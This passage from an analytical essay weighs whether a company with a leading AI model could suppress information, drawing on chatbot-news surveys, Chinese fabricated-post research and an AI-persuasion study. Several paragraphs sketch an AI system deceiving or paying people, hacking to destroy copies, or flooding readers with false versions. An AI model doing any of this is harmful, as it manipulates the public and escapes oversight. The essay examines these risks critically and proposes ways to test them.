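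An omission matters more when more people rely on the assistant. The best recent figures are for news, where weekly use of AI chatbots rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute. Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes these users as "a small but growing share of the public".

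People who use chatbots for news seldom check what they are told. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If Alder's assistant served half of the chatbot news audience, leaving out a story would affect about 5% of people in a given week, and most of them would probably have other chances to hear it. Dependence may be much greater in other areas, such as programming, but it can't be estimated from the news survey.

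### Drowning and discrediting the truth

A censor that can't remove information can try to distract people from it. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district, which contained 43,757 posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. From these, they estimated that government workers across China wrote about 448 million such posts a year. The workers mostly praised China or its revolutionary history and hardly ever argued with the government's critics. The timing of the posts suggested that the aim was to change the subject when protest seemed possible.

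A model that wrote one post a second would produce about 32 million a year, so 15 copies could match this entire output. Writing the posts is therefore no longer the hard part, but the censor still needs accounts that look like real people's, on platforms whose owners may try to remove them.

AI is also good at changing people's minds, which is harder than distracting them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human experts tried to persuade strangers to support positions on British policy. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI was still more persuasive than debaters who came back after practising against it.

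The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which would help a censor discredit something true.

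However, among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A censor would have to keep talking to people to keep them persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms control who can contact their users, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation.

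The experiments also compare AI with people, while the argument about growing gaps concerns one AI system far ahead of others. If AI's advantage comes from speed, a model a year behind the frontier that writes just as fast might persuade nearly as well, and critics of the leading system could use it. Researchers could test this by having a strong and a weaker model argue opposite sides to the same person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides have equally good AI, power may go to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

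Flooding works less well on readers who can test a claim. Suppose Alder publishes 99 false versions of Birch's training method, and each version takes a day to try. A third company would need about 50 days on average to find the real one, or about five days with ten teams. The false versions would delay the company but wouldn't stop it from finding the method. A historian with only one surviving account of an event can't test it this way, so false versions could do lasting damage. Digital signatures help in both cases if the real author signed the original and readers already have a trustworthy way to check the signature.

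### Means that nobody has foreseen

One reply is that this covers only methods people already know. A much more capable system might find others, just as a chess program beats people with moves they didn't expect. We can be confident that the program will win without being able to say how.

The reply is partly persuasive, because AI systems have already found software flaws and mathematical results that people had missed. Similar discoveries about censorship probably remain to be made, especially in software, where one overlooked flaw can affect millions of machines.

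But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, while a system trying to suppress a printed paper in somebody's drawer may have no way to act on it directly. It would need a person's help, which it might get by persuasion, payment or deception. Those methods are familiar, and the person could refuse or tell others. Other limits hold however inventive the system is. It couldn't feasibly guess a 128-bit key, for example, though it might find an attack that doesn't rely on guessing.

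The reply also doesn't specify how large the lead must be. It could apply to a tenfold lead or a thousandfold one, so it can't support a claim that a particular gap would be dangerous. Defining a large enough lead as one that confers Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage doesn't help, because that makes the premise true by definition.

It also leaves out followers such as Birch. If Birch is six months behind Alder, it may soon discover the same method, or at least learn to detect it. Alder's method would have to succeed within those months or hold back Birch as well. The six-month lead matters most for destroying copies, because people can't recover information once every copy is gone, whereas they can correct a filtered answer once they know about it.

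A practical attack on a well-studied cipher, discovered by AI, would clearly favour the reply. Researchers could also hide documents across a closed test network and ask models of different strengths to make them unavailable. If stronger models succeeded far more often with the same access, using routes the researchers hadn't listed, the reply would deserve much more weight. If success depended on how much of the network a model controlled, and barely rose over several generations of models, the reply would deserve less weight. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence against the reply, because nobody would be able to report a case in which the censorship had worked perfectly.

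### Capability and position

China's censors in 2011 had no language models, but they controlled the network and could punish websites that disobeyed. They removed posts within a day and kept most of the public away from foreign sites. Suppose instead that Alder has a far better model than anyone else but no users and no control over any network. It could not filter anyone's answers, and it could cut connections only by attacking them. Filtering and most blocking therefore depend on having users or controlling a network, so the company with the most users could filter more effectively than the company with the best model.

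A capability gap matters more for hacking to destroy copies, breaking encryption and knocking sites offline. The relevant gap is between the attacker and the best tools the defenders have. Birch's model could help defend a library against Alder's even if it were some months behind. Flooding needs little or no lead, since ordinary models already write faster than people can read, but it needs access to an audience.

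A lead in capability can help a company gain control over information that others hold. A much better assistant attracts users, and the company can use the income to buy data centres, hosting companies or the software that other people's computers run on. As more people and businesses depend on that company, their copies and sources become less independent, and the company can reach more of them at once. This usually takes years and leaves a public record of sales and takeovers. A regulator worried about control over information would therefore learn more from how many people rely on a single provider than from the score gap on the ECI. Governments can also create this dependence directly by requiring everyone to use an approved assistant, even if it isn't the most capable one.
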